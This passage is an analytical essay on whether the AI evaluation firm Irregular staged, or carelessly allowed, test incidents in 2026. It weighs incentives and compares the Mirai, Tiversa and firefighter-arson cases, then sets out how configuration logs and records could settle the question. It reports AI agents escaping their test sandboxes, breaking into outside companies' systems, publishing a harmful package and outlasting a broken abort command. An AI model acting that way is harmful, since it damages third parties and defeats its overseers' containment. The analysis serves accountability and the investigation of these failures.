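Accusers can probably easily overestimate how much an incident raises the chance of a law that benefits evaluators. Evaluators gain only from laws that create paid work for them, which excludes the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act already existed in draft and has support from at least one large developer, so an incident can't account for its whole chance of passing. If it passed, some of the work it created might replace work that state laws had already created, because the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new audit duties.

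Irregular's share could well be higher than 10% at first, since it has few rivals. But a guaranteed market would attract competitors, and Fathom says the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work was unreliable. A firm known for letting models onto the internet would also be a doubtful candidate for the first licence.

The chance of exposure is the hardest to judge. An incident has to become public before it can influence legislators, and publicity brings investigators. But they are unlikely to learn an engineer's motive from a model's transcripts, and someone who acted alone and wrote nothing down might be able to pass the incident off as a mistake. In the illustrative example, if the chance of exposure fell to 1%, the expected gain from staging an incident would barely exceed the expected loss.

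The condition also leaves out the cost of looking careless, which a firm would bear even if nobody discovered the sabotage. If a firm worth $450 million expected an apparent blunder to reduce its value by 5%, it would expect to lose $22.5 million from that alone. Irregular may have avoided this loss, but a founder planning an incident could hardly have counted on doing so.

The calculation also simplifies by treating the firm as one person. A founder who owns a fifth of the shares receives roughly a fifth of any gain and bears a fifth of any fall in the firm's value, but would serve all of any prison sentence. An engineer with few shares would have even less reason to take the risk for the company's benefit.

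### The free-rider problem

In the illustrative example, evaluators as a group would profit from staging an incident, with an expected gain of $50 million (5% of $1 billion) against an expected loss of $22.5 million. But the firm that stages the incident bears the whole loss and receives only a tenth of the gain, or $5 million, so each firm would do better if a competitor took the risk.

If an evaluation firm staged an incident to bring about regulation, its competitors would share the benefit without taking the risk. Economists call this a free-rider problem. It usually explains why people contribute too little to something that benefits them all, such as a trade campaign or a flood wall, but here it would discourage a crime. Apollo Research didn't have to cause the Hugging Face breach to cite it as a warning, and if Congress passes an audit law, a firm that had no incident of its own can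 apply for the work with a cleaner record. If a saboteur were exposed, competitors might even profit by taking over its clients.

Several evaluators could in theory agree to share the risk, or a large firm could act alone if it expected to win enough of the new market. But an agreement would require more people to know about the plan, and any of them might later reveal it. If the plan were exposed, developers might conclude that no outside tester was safe, which would hurt the innocent firms too. The group's expected loss would then exceed the $22.5 million in the example, and staging an incident might no longer be profitable even for the industry as a whole.

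### Someone who wants the law itself

The condition is much weaker against a person who wants AI development slowed. That person benefits from the law directly, whoever gets the audit contracts. Let U stand for the most they would pay for the law if it were for sale. Their condition becomes

d × (U + s × V) > q × L

With the same illustrative numbers, the condition holds once U exceeds $350 million. That is an enormous value for an engineer to place on a law, but somebody who believes the law would noticeably reduce the chance of human extinction might value it far more and consider the loss of a company trivial by comparison.

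Sharing the benefit is also less of a problem for such a person, because a safer world is worth no less to them when others enjoy it too, whereas audit fees paid to one firm can't go to another. Believers can still hope that somebody else will take the risk, but they can find it worthwhile without getting a large share of the benefit.

The believer would have to worry about the cause as well as the company. If it came out that a safety advocate had arranged an attack on an innocent business, opponents of regulation would use it for years. Suppose exposure would reduce the chance of the law by k. Leaving money aside, staging then helps the cause only if

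d > q × k

Staging an incident helps the believer only if it makes the law more likely overall, however terrible they think an AI catastrophe would be. The value they place on the law doesn't change this, because the gain from staging and the loss from exposure are both changes in the chance of the same law. If the incident adds 5 percentage points to that chance and exposure would take away 50, staging helps only while the chance of exposure is below 10%, as it is at the 5% used earlier.

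The accusation makes more sense if the motive is ideological rather than commercial. But that version needs more evidence about particular people, because the accuser has to identify someone who had that motive, controlled the test environment and expected the resulting law to slow AI development. The record of 2026 offers little support for that expectation. The FRONTIER Act would mainly require disclosure and auditing, and as introduced it would override some state rules that safety advocates might prefer to keep.

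### The incentive to please the client

Evaluators' incentive to keep quiet about bad news is simpler and better documented than their alleged incentive to stage incidents. A firm that depends on a few developers has reason to give them results they find acceptable, deliver quickly and avoid embarrassing them. An incident that forces three or four clients to apologise in public embarrasses the companies the firm depends on.

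The best evidence on how much this kind of pressure matters comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to submit environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported more pollution than the plant wanted could expect to be replaced by a more lenient one.

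The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a new system. Those plants no longer chose their auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, the results were largely made up. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Those who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the change didn't come only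 from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement.

The trial changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. A chimney test is also easier to repeat than a test of an unreleased AI model, and Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator, while Irregular reports mainly to its customers. A developer may sometimes welcome an alarming result, because a high hacking score can help it advertise a powerful model and because it may sincerely want to learn about a danger before release. An evaluator that wants to please a client could therefore favour impressive scores inside the sandbox, but wanting to please the client gives it no reason to let the client's model attack a third party.

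Despite those differences, the Gujarat result fits Irregular's conduct after the break-ins better than the staging theory does. Irregular played the break-ins down and let its customers speak first.

A law requiring audits would increase the evaluators' income without necessarily removing this pressure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned Reason magazine that the Kill Switch Act could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only the minimum. Compulsory audits could have the same effect if developers could choose a lenient verifier. The power to revoke licences under the FRONTIER Act might deter the worst cases, much as repeat measurements did in Gujarat, but only if somebody regularly checks the verifiers' work.

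## Proven and alleged cases of protection firms causing the harm

A firm can have a motive to stage an incident and never act on it. Past cases can partly answer whether people who sell protection ever create the danger themselves. Most of the cases used here involve two security firms and the American fire service, and the evidence ranges from guilty pleas to a rough count of newspaper stories.

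### The Mirai botnet

ProTraf Solutions sold defences against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or server with junk traffic from thousands of hijacked devices until real visitors can't reach it. In December 2017 its co-founders, Paras Jha and Josiah White, and a third man, Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty to conspiring to operate Mirai, a botnet, or network of hijacked devices under one group's control. According to the Justice Department, Mirai consisted of hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, and the three men used it for powerful DDoS attacks in 2016.

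In the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2017), Jha admitted that he and his partners built the botnet to attack "business competitors" and people they held grudges against, rent it to other criminals, and extort "protection money" from hosting companies. In August 2016, he contacted an American company while attacking it and demanded payment to stop.

The competition was mostly over servers for the video game Minecraft. A large server could earn its owner more than $50,000 a month, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017), and players quickly left if it kept failing. Techdirt's *How Minecraft Led To The Mirai Botnet* (2017) quotes the FBI agent Bill Walton as saying that the men first developed Mirai to "corner the Minecraft market" and only then realised how powerful it was. According to PBS's *Massive 2016 Botnet Attack Traced to Video Game Grudges*,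 they hoped to attract players to their own server or sell subscriptions to Jha's defence service.

The claim that Jha sold ProTraf's services to his victims comes from journalists and people in the industry. The facts he admitted in the plea agreement don't include it and don't name the firm. After the guilty pleas, KrebsOnSecurity (2017) wrote that Jha and White would attack an organisation and then either extort it or offer it a defence they claimed was uniquely effective. Robert Coelho, vice president of a rival firm called ProxyPipe, told Krebs that ProTraf's people had repeatedly knocked his company offline in 2015 and that many of his customers had then moved to ProTraf. Coelho was hardly neutral, and the 2015 attacks used an older botnet, so the Mirai pleas don't confirm his account. But Jha did admit that he attacked a competitor the following year.

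Coelho also said he had told his customers who was attacking them. Some moved to ProTraf anyway, because they were losing money while they were offline. This slightly weakens the argument that Irregular's clients would have left if they suspected sabotage, since customers sometimes tolerate a supplier they have reason to distrust. The cases are only loosely similar, though, because ProxyPipe's customers heard the accusation from a competitor of ProTraf that wanted to keep their business, while Irregular's clients could examine what their own models had done.

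Jha also pleaded guilty to attacking Rutgers University, where he was a student, between November 2014 and September 2016. During the attacks, an anonymous person claiming responsibility taunted the university and urged it to buy DDoS protection. He told a blogger that a client was paying him and that he would get extra if Rutgers signed up with a provider, though he may have invented the client. According to the Open University, Rutgers spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on better security, so the attacks created demand for protection regardless of who supplied it. This is the part of the Mirai story that most resembles an evaluator hoping an incident will enlarge the market for testing.

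#### How investigators identified the authors

Some victims suspected ProTraf early. One hosting company noticed that the attacker had hit an internet address it kept hidden, which ProTraf knew because the company had once been its customer. Krebs, whose site Mirai had forced offline for nearly four days in September 2016, spent four months investigating and named Jha and White in January 2017. One clue was a list of programming languages that Mirai's anonymous author had posted on a hacking forum, which closely matched the list on Jha's LinkedIn page. An old username of Jha's also led Krebs to a list of anime series that its owner had watched. The list included *Mirai Nikki*, and the botnet's author had told Coelho in a chat that he had named it after that series.

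The guilty pleas came about 11 months after Krebs's article and 16 months after the conspiracy began. The plea in the Rutgers case came about three years after the first attack.

Once investigators knew who controlled the Mirai botnet, they had little left to prove about intent, because nobody floods a competitor's server by accident. Jha had also tried to hide his role by erasing the virtual machine that ran Mirai and by publishing the botnet's code, which would give him an innocent explanation if the police found a copy on his computer. In Irregular's case, by contrast, the owner of the test environment with the open connection is known, and the dispute is about why the connection was open.

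Jha published the code for Mirai, his main tool, partly for concealment, so openness is not proof of innocence. Publication also made it harder to assign blame, because other criminals then built their own versions of Mirai. One of these botnets probably carried out the best-known Mirai attack, which disrupted Twitter and Netflix in October 2016. The Open University says there was no convincing evidence that Jha and White were responsible for that attack.

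The punishment in the main case was lighter than the five-year maximum prison sentence. The Justice Department's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime* lists five years of probation for each man, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution. The men had begun helping the FBI before they were charged. Prosecutors estimated their work at well over 1,000 hours and asked for an 85% reduction in sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Government’s Motion for Downward Departure Pursuant to U.S.S.G. § 5K1.1* (2018). An evaluator caught staging an incident couldn't count on similar treatment, but the case shows that the punishment isn't always as severe as the law allows.

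### Tiversa and LabMD

Tiversa was a data-security firm that looked for leaked files on peer-to-peer networks, which let users copy files directly from one another's computers. It found a file of patients' personal information from LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, and tried to sell LabMD its services, but LabMD refused. The FTC later brought a case against LabMD for poor data security, using evidence from Tiversa that the file had spread to identity thieves.

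In May 2015 Richard Wallace, a former Tiversa employee, testified that this evidence was false. According to ZwillGen's (2015) summary, Wallace said he had altered Tiversa's data store to make it look as if the file had been found at four internet addresses, some belonging to known identity thieves, and had written the list of addresses that the FTC's lawyers put into evidence. He said the chief executive, Robert Boback, had told him to do this, and that Tiversa had reported LabMD to the FTC to punish it for not buying its services. Massari, writing for LabMD's side, adds that Wallace said LabMD was on a list of several companies given to the FTC, all of which had refused to hire Tiversa.

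The information reached the agency in 2009 through a body called the Privacy Institute, according to a proposed finding reproduced in an FTC filing. A proposed finding is only what one party asks the judge to accept.

Tiversa rejected Wallace's claims as "baseless and unsubstantiated" in a statement quoted in *FTC passes on presenting a rebuttal witness in FTC v. LabMD* (2015), and promised to answer them in a separate lawsuit in Pennsylvania. Tiversa also pointed out that Wallace had confirmed downloading the file himself, using the same file-sharing software that millions of people used. So LabMD's file had been exposed. If Wallace was telling the truth, Tiversa made up what happened to the file after the leak but didn't cause the leak itself.

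#### What the judge, the Commission and the court decided

The National Law Review reports that the FTC's lawyers called no witnesses to rebut Wallace, and that the agency's staff said they would stop relying on some of Tiversa's evidence. They argued instead that LabMD's poor security had put patients at risk, even without proof that anyone had misused the file. In November 2015 the FTC's chief administrative law judge, D. Michael Chappell, dismissed the complaint. According to the FTC, he concluded that its lawyers had proved at best the "possibility" of harm.

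Chappell also considered Tiversa's evidence unreliable and Wallace's testimony credible, according to Health Data Management's *FTC Data Security Complaint against LabMD Dismissed, But Damage Done*. He found that after Tiversa met FTC staff in autumn 2009, Boback directed Wallace to generate false information about the file's spread. A later LabMD filing cites a footnote in the Commission's opinion for this finding. The footnote attributes the finding to Chappell, so it doesn't prove that the commissioners agreed with him.

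The commissioners reversed his decision in July 2016 and held LabMD liable. In the announcement reproduced in *FTC reverses ALJ in LabMD case, finds for itself* (Dissent, 2016), the Commission faulted LabMD for unreasonable security. LabMD's security could have been unreasonable even if all four addresses were fake, so the ruling was not necessarily a victory for Tiversa.

In June 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the Commission's order on technical grounds. Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) explains that the order didn't tell LabMD to stop any particular unfair practice, so no court could enforce it. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the judges' complaint that the order demanded a complete overhaul but said "precious little" about how to carry one out. The judges only assumed for the sake of argument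 that LabMD's negligence was unlawful. Thomas (2018), in *The Eleventh Circuit Avoids Opining on the FTC’s Authority to Police Negligent*, notes that the ruling was narrow. The court did not have to decide whether Tiversa had lied.

The fabrication is better established than an ordinary allegation because an administrative judge heard from the man who said he did it and found that it happened. It is still less well established than the Mirai case, since Tiversa denied it and nobody pleaded guilty to it in these proceedings.

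#### Why it took so long

More than five years passed between the 2009 meeting and Wallace's testimony. For much of that time, the officials had no strong reason to test Tiversa's story. The FTC had told its expert witnesses to assume that the breach had happened, according to *FTC v. LabMD ruling issued* (2015). One commissioner, Rosch, objected in 2012 when his colleagues refused to narrow or withdraw the FTC's demand for information from LabMD, a dissent ZwillGen calls prescient. The correction came too late to save LabMD, which had effectively gone out of business in January 2014, according to Jackson Walker's *FTC Fails to Prove Case Against LabMD*.

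Documents alone might not have exposed the scheme. In another filing, LabMD alleged that Boback had contradicted himself about the four addresses and that Tiversa had withheld documents. It also described two emails that Tiversa had offered as proof that Wallace couldn't have fabricated the list. A judge comparing these papers might have suspected something but not known who had changed the data or why. Wallace could explain both, but he had admitted to fabrication and to helping deceive a federal agency, so the judge had to decide whether to believe him.

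Wallace's delay is a reason not to read much into the absence of a whistleblower in the AI cases. The first disclosures about Irregular came in July 2026, so a whistleblower who took as long as Wallace would not appear until the 2030s. The Tiversa case also shows that carelessness and deliberate deception can occur in the same affair, since LabMD did leave a file exposed and Tiversa exaggerated the exposure.

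### Firefighter arson

Krebs compared Jha and White to firemen who get paid to put out fires they started. Firefighters do sometimes commit arson, and some then respond to the fires they set, but pay is probably not the motive in most cases.

The National Volunteer Fire Council's *Firefighter Arson* estimates that American police probably arrest more than 100 firefighters for arson each year, out of over a million nationwide. The council infers this from the number of media reports, a weak method because a small-town arrest may never make the news and a sensational one may be reported many times. The summary of the council's *Report on the Firefighter Arson Problem* (2015) states the same number as fact. Claims Journal (2013) repeats an estimate of 100 from the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*. It also cites Matthew Hinds-Aldrich, who wrote the council's 2011 report on the subject, so these sources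 may all rely on the same rough guess.

If the estimate is correct, there is one arrest a year for every 10,000 firefighters. The United States has 29,452 fire departments, according to the National Volunteer Fire Council's *Volunteer Fire Service Fact Sheet* (2026), so at most about one department in 295 would have an arrest in a given year.

The true number of arsonists is probably higher, but nobody can say by how much. Firehouse's *Arson Cases Often Very Diificult To Solve* (2003) estimates that only 2% of arsons end in a conviction. Multiplying the 100 arrests by 50 would not correct for this, because the council counts arrests, some of which must involve innocent people, while the 2% refers to fires, and one person can set many. A volunteer firefighter arrested in Missouri over a single garage fire was suspected of setting 14 others. Firefighters may also be easier to catch than other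 arsonists because colleagues notice them, or harder because they know how investigators work.

The motive is also unclear. Claims Journal reports that the FBI and several universities have studied whether firefighters turn into arsonists or arsonists are drawn to firefighting, and says the typical offender is 17 to 25 years old. About 82% of fire departments are entirely or mostly volunteer, and an unpaid teenager earns no wages from another fire. Excitement or a wish to look heroic seems a more likely motive. Intent is comparatively easy to prove, because showing that someone lit a fire in a stranger's garage usually shows that he meant to. The arrest figures don't show how long offenders had been active or who reported them.

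These cases also involve individuals acting against their own departments' interests. The equivalent at an evaluation firm would be a lone engineer who wanted a dramatic incident for his own satisfaction. That would be a serious breach of trust, but unrelated to effective altruism or regulation.

### Private gain and legislation

The Mirai and Tiversa cases show that a security firm might create or invent a threat. They are much weaker evidence that one would do so to bring about a law.

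Jha expected to profit from hosting companies that gave in to extortion and from a rival's frustrated players, who needed another server. According to Wallace, Tiversa wanted revenge on LabMD for turning it down. LabMD's fate might also have persuaded other reluctant customers to buy. Neither Jha nor Tiversa had to share these gains with competitors, so they didn't face the free-rider problem that would discourage an evaluator from staging an incident.

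Jha also had far more control over the harm. In the chat with Coelho, he described attacking a popular Minecraft server for 45 seconds every 20 minutes, just long enough to disconnect the players and enrage them. He could stop whenever someone paid. An evaluator who left a connection open would not be able to control what followed in this way.

Anonymity also made the Mirai scheme practical. Jha attacked under false names, so ProTraf could keep finding customers under its own name as long as nobody could prove the connection. Irregular, by contrast, ran its tests for clients who knew who it was.

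Nobody in these three cases caused harm to obtain legislation. Tiversa comes closest because it used a government agency, but it did so to have existing law enforced against one company. A safety organisation that had caused an accident to win a new law would be a much better precedent for the accusation. Three cases can't show that this has never happened, and an accuser who knows of an example should produce it.

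### Why the cases give no base rate

It is tempting to go from "this has happened" to an estimate of how often it happens. For that, one would need the number of protection firms that did nothing of the kind, and nobody writes court judgments about them. One would also need to know how many guilty firms were never caught. If k is the number of known cases, N the number of firms and p the chance that a guilty firm is exposed, a rough estimate of the share of guilty firms is

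k / (p × N)

Suppose that k is 2, for Mirai and Tiversa. The other numbers below are invented to show how much depends on them.

| Firms in the comparison (N) | Chance of exposure (p) | Implied share of guilty firms |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.08% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 500 | 5% | 8% |

The same two cases thus fit a rate of either fewer than one firm in a thousand or about one in twelve. Counting more carefully wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because someone would still have to choose which firms to include. ProTraf was a tiny company run by two young men with a history on hacking forums. A rate for firms like that would be of little use in judging a government institute, or a company with venture capital backing and some of the largest AI developers as clients.

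The chance that a particular incident was deliberate depends on how often firms have genuine accidents, as well as on how many firms stage incidents. Imagine 1,000 firms, of which 1% stage one incident each. If half of the firms also have one genuine accident, 10 of the 510 incidents are staged, or about 2%. If only 1% have an accident, half of the incidents are staged. The summer of 2026 looked more like the first example, given the accidents at OpenAI, AISI and Frontier Security. Carelessness is therefore the more likely starting assumption about Irregular, though configuration records and internal messages could overturn it.

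## How the sabotage claim could be tested

To find out whether an engineer left an internet connection open by accident or on purpose, an investigator has to look at what people did before the model started and after it got out, because the model's transcripts can't show the engineer's intent.

### What each version predicts

| Evidence | Sabotage | Permissive design | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
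| Who changed the network setting, and when | Someone removes a working block, without a request or with a false reason | A designer picks the open setting after a colleague has proposed a tighter one | Nobody sets up the block, or someone opens it for a legitimate test and forgets it |
| Internal messages | Talk of wanting an incident, or deletions after the discovery | Awareness of the risk, together with interest in a striking result | Surprise at the break-ins; earlier complaints about deadlines |
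| Written test specification | Requires isolation, which the actual setting contradicts | Allows internet access for a thin reason, or avoids the subject | Missing, out of date, or read differently by the two companies |
| Reaction to early alarms | Someone silences the alarm or explains it away | Someone understands the alarm and lets the test run on to see what happens | Nobody looks, or the staff misread it |
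| Speed and route of disclosure | News reaches reporters or officials quickly, perhaps through a tip | The firm soon publishes the escape as a finding | Slow; a client or victim finds out first |
| Timing against votes and bills | Discovery comes before a decision it could influence | No relation to votes; perhaps close to a paper or a funding round | No relation |

The history of the network setting is the most useful of these. A change normally leaves a record with a username and a time, and engineers rarely remove a working block without a reason they can give.

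Timing is the least useful evidence, because an incident will nearly always fall close to legislative action on some AI bill. Suppose legislators introduce, debate or vote on such bills on 30 days scattered at random through the year. The chance that a given date falls within a week of at least one of those days is 1 − (350/365)³⁰, or about 72%. For timing to count as evidence, an accuser would have to say in advance which votes a saboteur would care about.

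Evidence for the exploitation claim would be in campaigners' drafts and emails, since the claim implies nothing about the test environment. Most of those documents would have no bearing on how the incident began. The exception would be if they showed that a campaigner had details of the Irregular break-ins before 23 July 2026, when Anthropic began searching its records. Someone would then have to explain where those details came from.

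A careful saboteur would prepare an innocent explanation, such as a request for internet access filed under a real test, so a clean log is weaker evidence of innocence than a suspicious log is of guilt. But the false request would have to match the client's copy of the specification and the memory of the colleague who supposedly made it, and the saboteur wouldn't control either.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has since given an account that investigators could check. According to Bloomberg, he said in November that an error had left the tests without the isolation they were supposed to have. If so, the tests were meant to be isolated, which counts against permissive design but fits either carelessness or sabotage. Some written record of the intended setup should also exist, and investigators could compare it with the real one. Lahav added that the problem was solved on "the same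 day where everything happened". The connection was open in January and Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July, so he presumably meant the day of the discovery. A dated record of the repair would show whether it was done that day.

### Who holds the records

Irregular should have most of the important records, including the history of its configuration files, its administrator account logs, its staff's messages and its specification for each exercise. Its clients have the prompts, the transcripts, the contracts and their side of the correspondence. If the tests ran on rented servers, the cloud provider may have its own log of administrative changes, which Irregular's staff couldn't easily edit.

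Some of this evidence may already be gone. Amazon's cloud service, for example, shows customers only the last 90 days of administrative changes unless they arrange to keep older records. On 23 July, a 90-day history would have reached back only to 24 April, about three months after the earliest known break-in, so an investigator would have to depend on whatever older records Irregular had chosen to save.

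Companies also have a legal duty to keep relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* explains how this applies to test logs under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If electronic records are lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they can't be replaced, a court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. It can impose the most serious penalties only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. Irregular could arguably have expected a lawsuit from 27 July onwards, so it would need to explain any logs deleted in August, whereas logs that expired on schedule in May would be little evidence of concealment.

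### Who has asked for them

The Federal Trade Commission has the strongest powers of anyone now investigating. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that it had sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, these went out on 14 October and cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. CBS News also reports that demands to third-party organisations will follow. Irregular would be an obvious recipient, though CBS News names none. The agency also plans to seek testimony from senior executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

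The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce its demands, but it is looking for violations of consumer protection law. It could establish that a company misled customers about safety without learning who opened the connection. The same applies to the eight state attorneys general who, Engadget reports, sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before. Suing lets them obtain documents from OpenAI and subpoena outsiders, as long as the material is relevant to their claims.

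Congress has mostly sent letters. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* describes a six-page letter that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent to OpenAI on 9 September, requesting answers by 1 October. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), one of his 16 questions asked for every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. A full answer would have to include the break-in during Irregular's test. Hawley also asked why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of trouble, which bears directly on the permissive-design claim.

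Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that another senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. The agencies could learn a good deal about the models from this information, but very little about anyone's motives.

Representatives wrote to OpenAI asking for its internal logs of the Hugging Face breach by 24 August, but Mother Jones reports that it provided only some of them, a week late. Companies may find it harder to respond late or in part once Congress changes hands. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the Democrats will control both chambers, and with them the power to subpoena, from 3 January 2027. Representative Casar, a Democrat, has asked the most pointed questions about Irregular's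 network logs, but he would still need a committee to take up the subject. The late-November entries in Hendrix and Jackson's list of planned investigations are largely about the chip-maker Nvidia.

The companies whose systems the models broke into could sue and demand records. The Record asked Irregular and three of its clients whether any victim was considering a lawsuit and whether the police had been in touch, but none of them answered. Police could get a warrant, though they might need help from the Israeli authorities to obtain records held in Tel Aviv.

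Clients might not need a court to get the records. A developer whose contract lets it inspect the evaluation firm's systems could ask for the configuration history. ComplexDiscovery notes that the relevant contract terms aren't public. Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore have already seen the decisive records and be unable to discuss them, or neither may ever have had the right to see them.

#### What outsiders have seen

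Outside researchers have had better access to the developers than to Irregular. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers can now use Anthropic's internal systems much as its own staff do. This access could expose a message from Irregular that an Anthropic employee received and ignored, but not a message between two people at Irregular.

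The review of the Hugging Face breach shows how much the terms of access matter. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" under supervision were no substitute for releasing the records, according to Mother Jones. Hawley complained, in the letter quoted by MeriTalk, that the reviewers couldn't query the unreleased model behind 95% of the attack activity and that OpenAI had redacted many important details about it. The reviewers saw little harm in the redactions, but they were studying the agents' behaviour, while Hawley wants to know what the company knew.

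Anthropic has released only one transcript from Irregular's tests and no other material from them. The transcript is from the run in which Mythos 5 published the harmful package. It is useful for studying the model but not for learning why the connection was open.

### Negligence, recklessness and intent

American criminal law often distinguishes four degrees of fault, following the Model Penal Code, a template many states have drawn on. A person acts negligently if they fail to notice a serious and unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and recklessly if they consciously disregard such a risk. They act knowingly if they are practically certain of the result, and purposely if they want it.

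Sabotage requires purpose, which is more than negligence or recklessness. An Irregular engineer who forgot to close the connection was at most negligent. The same engineer would have been reckless if they saw models attacking outside systems in the spring, understood what was happening and let the tests continue. The permissive-design claim usually amounts to recklessness too, since the designer accepts a risk of escape without being sure it will happen.

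The difference between negligence and recklessness depends on what a person actually noticed, so the early alarms matter. Hawley has called OpenAI's decision to continue its tests "reckless", but to prove that in the legal sense, he would need to show that the people who made the decision understood the danger. MeriTalk notes that the outside review he relied on didn't establish when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI's account of the 27 June alarm doesn't make clear what its responders understood.

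American courts can also hold a manager responsible for wilful blindness, in which a person believes something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. An evaluator who suspected that models were reaching the internet and told staff not to check the logs might fit that description, but one who never thought about it wouldn't.

Even negligence would not be easy to prove in court. According to ComplexDiscovery, network restrictions and continuous monitoring are recognised good practice, but there is no settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations yet. Irregular could argue that it did roughly what its competitors did, and AISI's open connection would support that argument. The argument would do little to excuse the failure to give clients the isolated environment they expected.

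The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a poor fit for an honest mistake, because its main hacking offences require intentional access. One of them covers reckless damage, but only after intentional access. A saboteur who opened the connection so that a model would attack a real company would face much greater legal risk, though a court would have to decide whether the model's access counted as his.

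Prosecutors could win a sabotage case without proving a political motive, because the law generally requires proof only of what a person meant to do, not why. An engineer who deliberately caused a break-in would be guilty whether the aim was a new law or revenge on a manager, so a conviction wouldn't by itself show that anyone wanted regulation. An acquittal wouldn't completely clear the engineer either, since the evidence of a deliberate act can fall short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require.

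### Comparing evaluators' fault rates

If people with ties to AI policy campaigns were staging incidents, their firms should have more containment failures than other firms doing similar tests.

The little evidence available points against the sabotage claim. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR has clearer links to AI safety donors than Irregular does, so on a simple count the evaluator with the stronger ties has fewer known incidents. But the scan was preliminary, and METR conducted it itself. The result also depends on how many comparable tests METR had run, which it didn't report.

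Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Irregular reports failures in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. METR would need about 30,000 comparable tests without a failure to show that its rate was below 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 tests without a failure, its true rate could still be as high as about 15 in 10,000, which is higher than the rate Irregular reports.

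Counting runs also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Thousands of runs can share one environment, and if somebody leaves its network connection open, all of those runs have an open connection. A better comparison would use the number of environments each firm built and the share of them with a wrong network setting. No evaluator has published those figures.

The field is also very small. If four of eight evaluators had policy ties and three of the eight had a serious containment fault, all three would be firms with ties about 7% of the time by chance (4 of the 56 possible combinations). Even a perfect pattern wouldn't be convincing in that case. The accuser also has to define a policy tie before looking at the results, because nearly any firm could fall in either group depending on whether a founder's board seat, an old grant or a former housemate counts.

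#### One fault and four clients

Four developers have disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests. If the incidents all come from one wrong setting in a reused environment, they count as one piece of evidence rather than four, because a single error affected everyone who used the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly treats Anthropic's four incidents as one problem in the supply of evaluations.

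If the configuration history showed that someone had opened the connection separately for each client after a colleague had closed it, the openings would be much closer to four independent observations, and carelessness would be a less plausible explanation.

#### Faults that nobody hears about

Every containment error in the news left an environment too open, which may look suspicious because honest mistakes probably go in both directions. But when an engineer closes an environment too tightly, the model can't reach a tool it needs and the run fails. Someone then fixes the setting and repeats the test, without any newspaper reporting it.

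Suppose a firm makes 100 network mistakes, leaving 50 environments open that should be closed and 50 closed that should be open, and 5 of the open ones lead to a break-in. The public then hears about only those five mistakes, all of which left environments open, even though the firm had no preference for openness.

Open faults also last longer. An engineer quickly notices a missing connection (a closed fault) because the test stops working, but an unwanted connection (an open fault) can go unnoticed for months while the results look normal. If both kinds occur equally often, but closed faults last one day and open faults last 180, an inspector who arrives on a random day should expect to find 180 times as many open faults as closed ones.

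Irregular's records of failed runs would be useful evidence. Frequent cases of connections blocked by mistake would suggest that the firm was careless in general. The sabotage claim would be stronger if its engineers had been careful with every setting except the one that let models out. The target that shut down after 24 hours and Anthropic's broken abort command hint at general carelessness, but these faults became known only because the models in those runs went on to attack real systems. Nobody has counted the failed runs that did not lead to an attack.

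Differences in search effort also distort the comparison. Anthropic found its fourth incident only after searching again, so a firm that has searched once, or never, may have faults it hasn't found. Ranking evaluators by disclosed incidents would penalise those whose clients searched hardest.

### A worked example with odds

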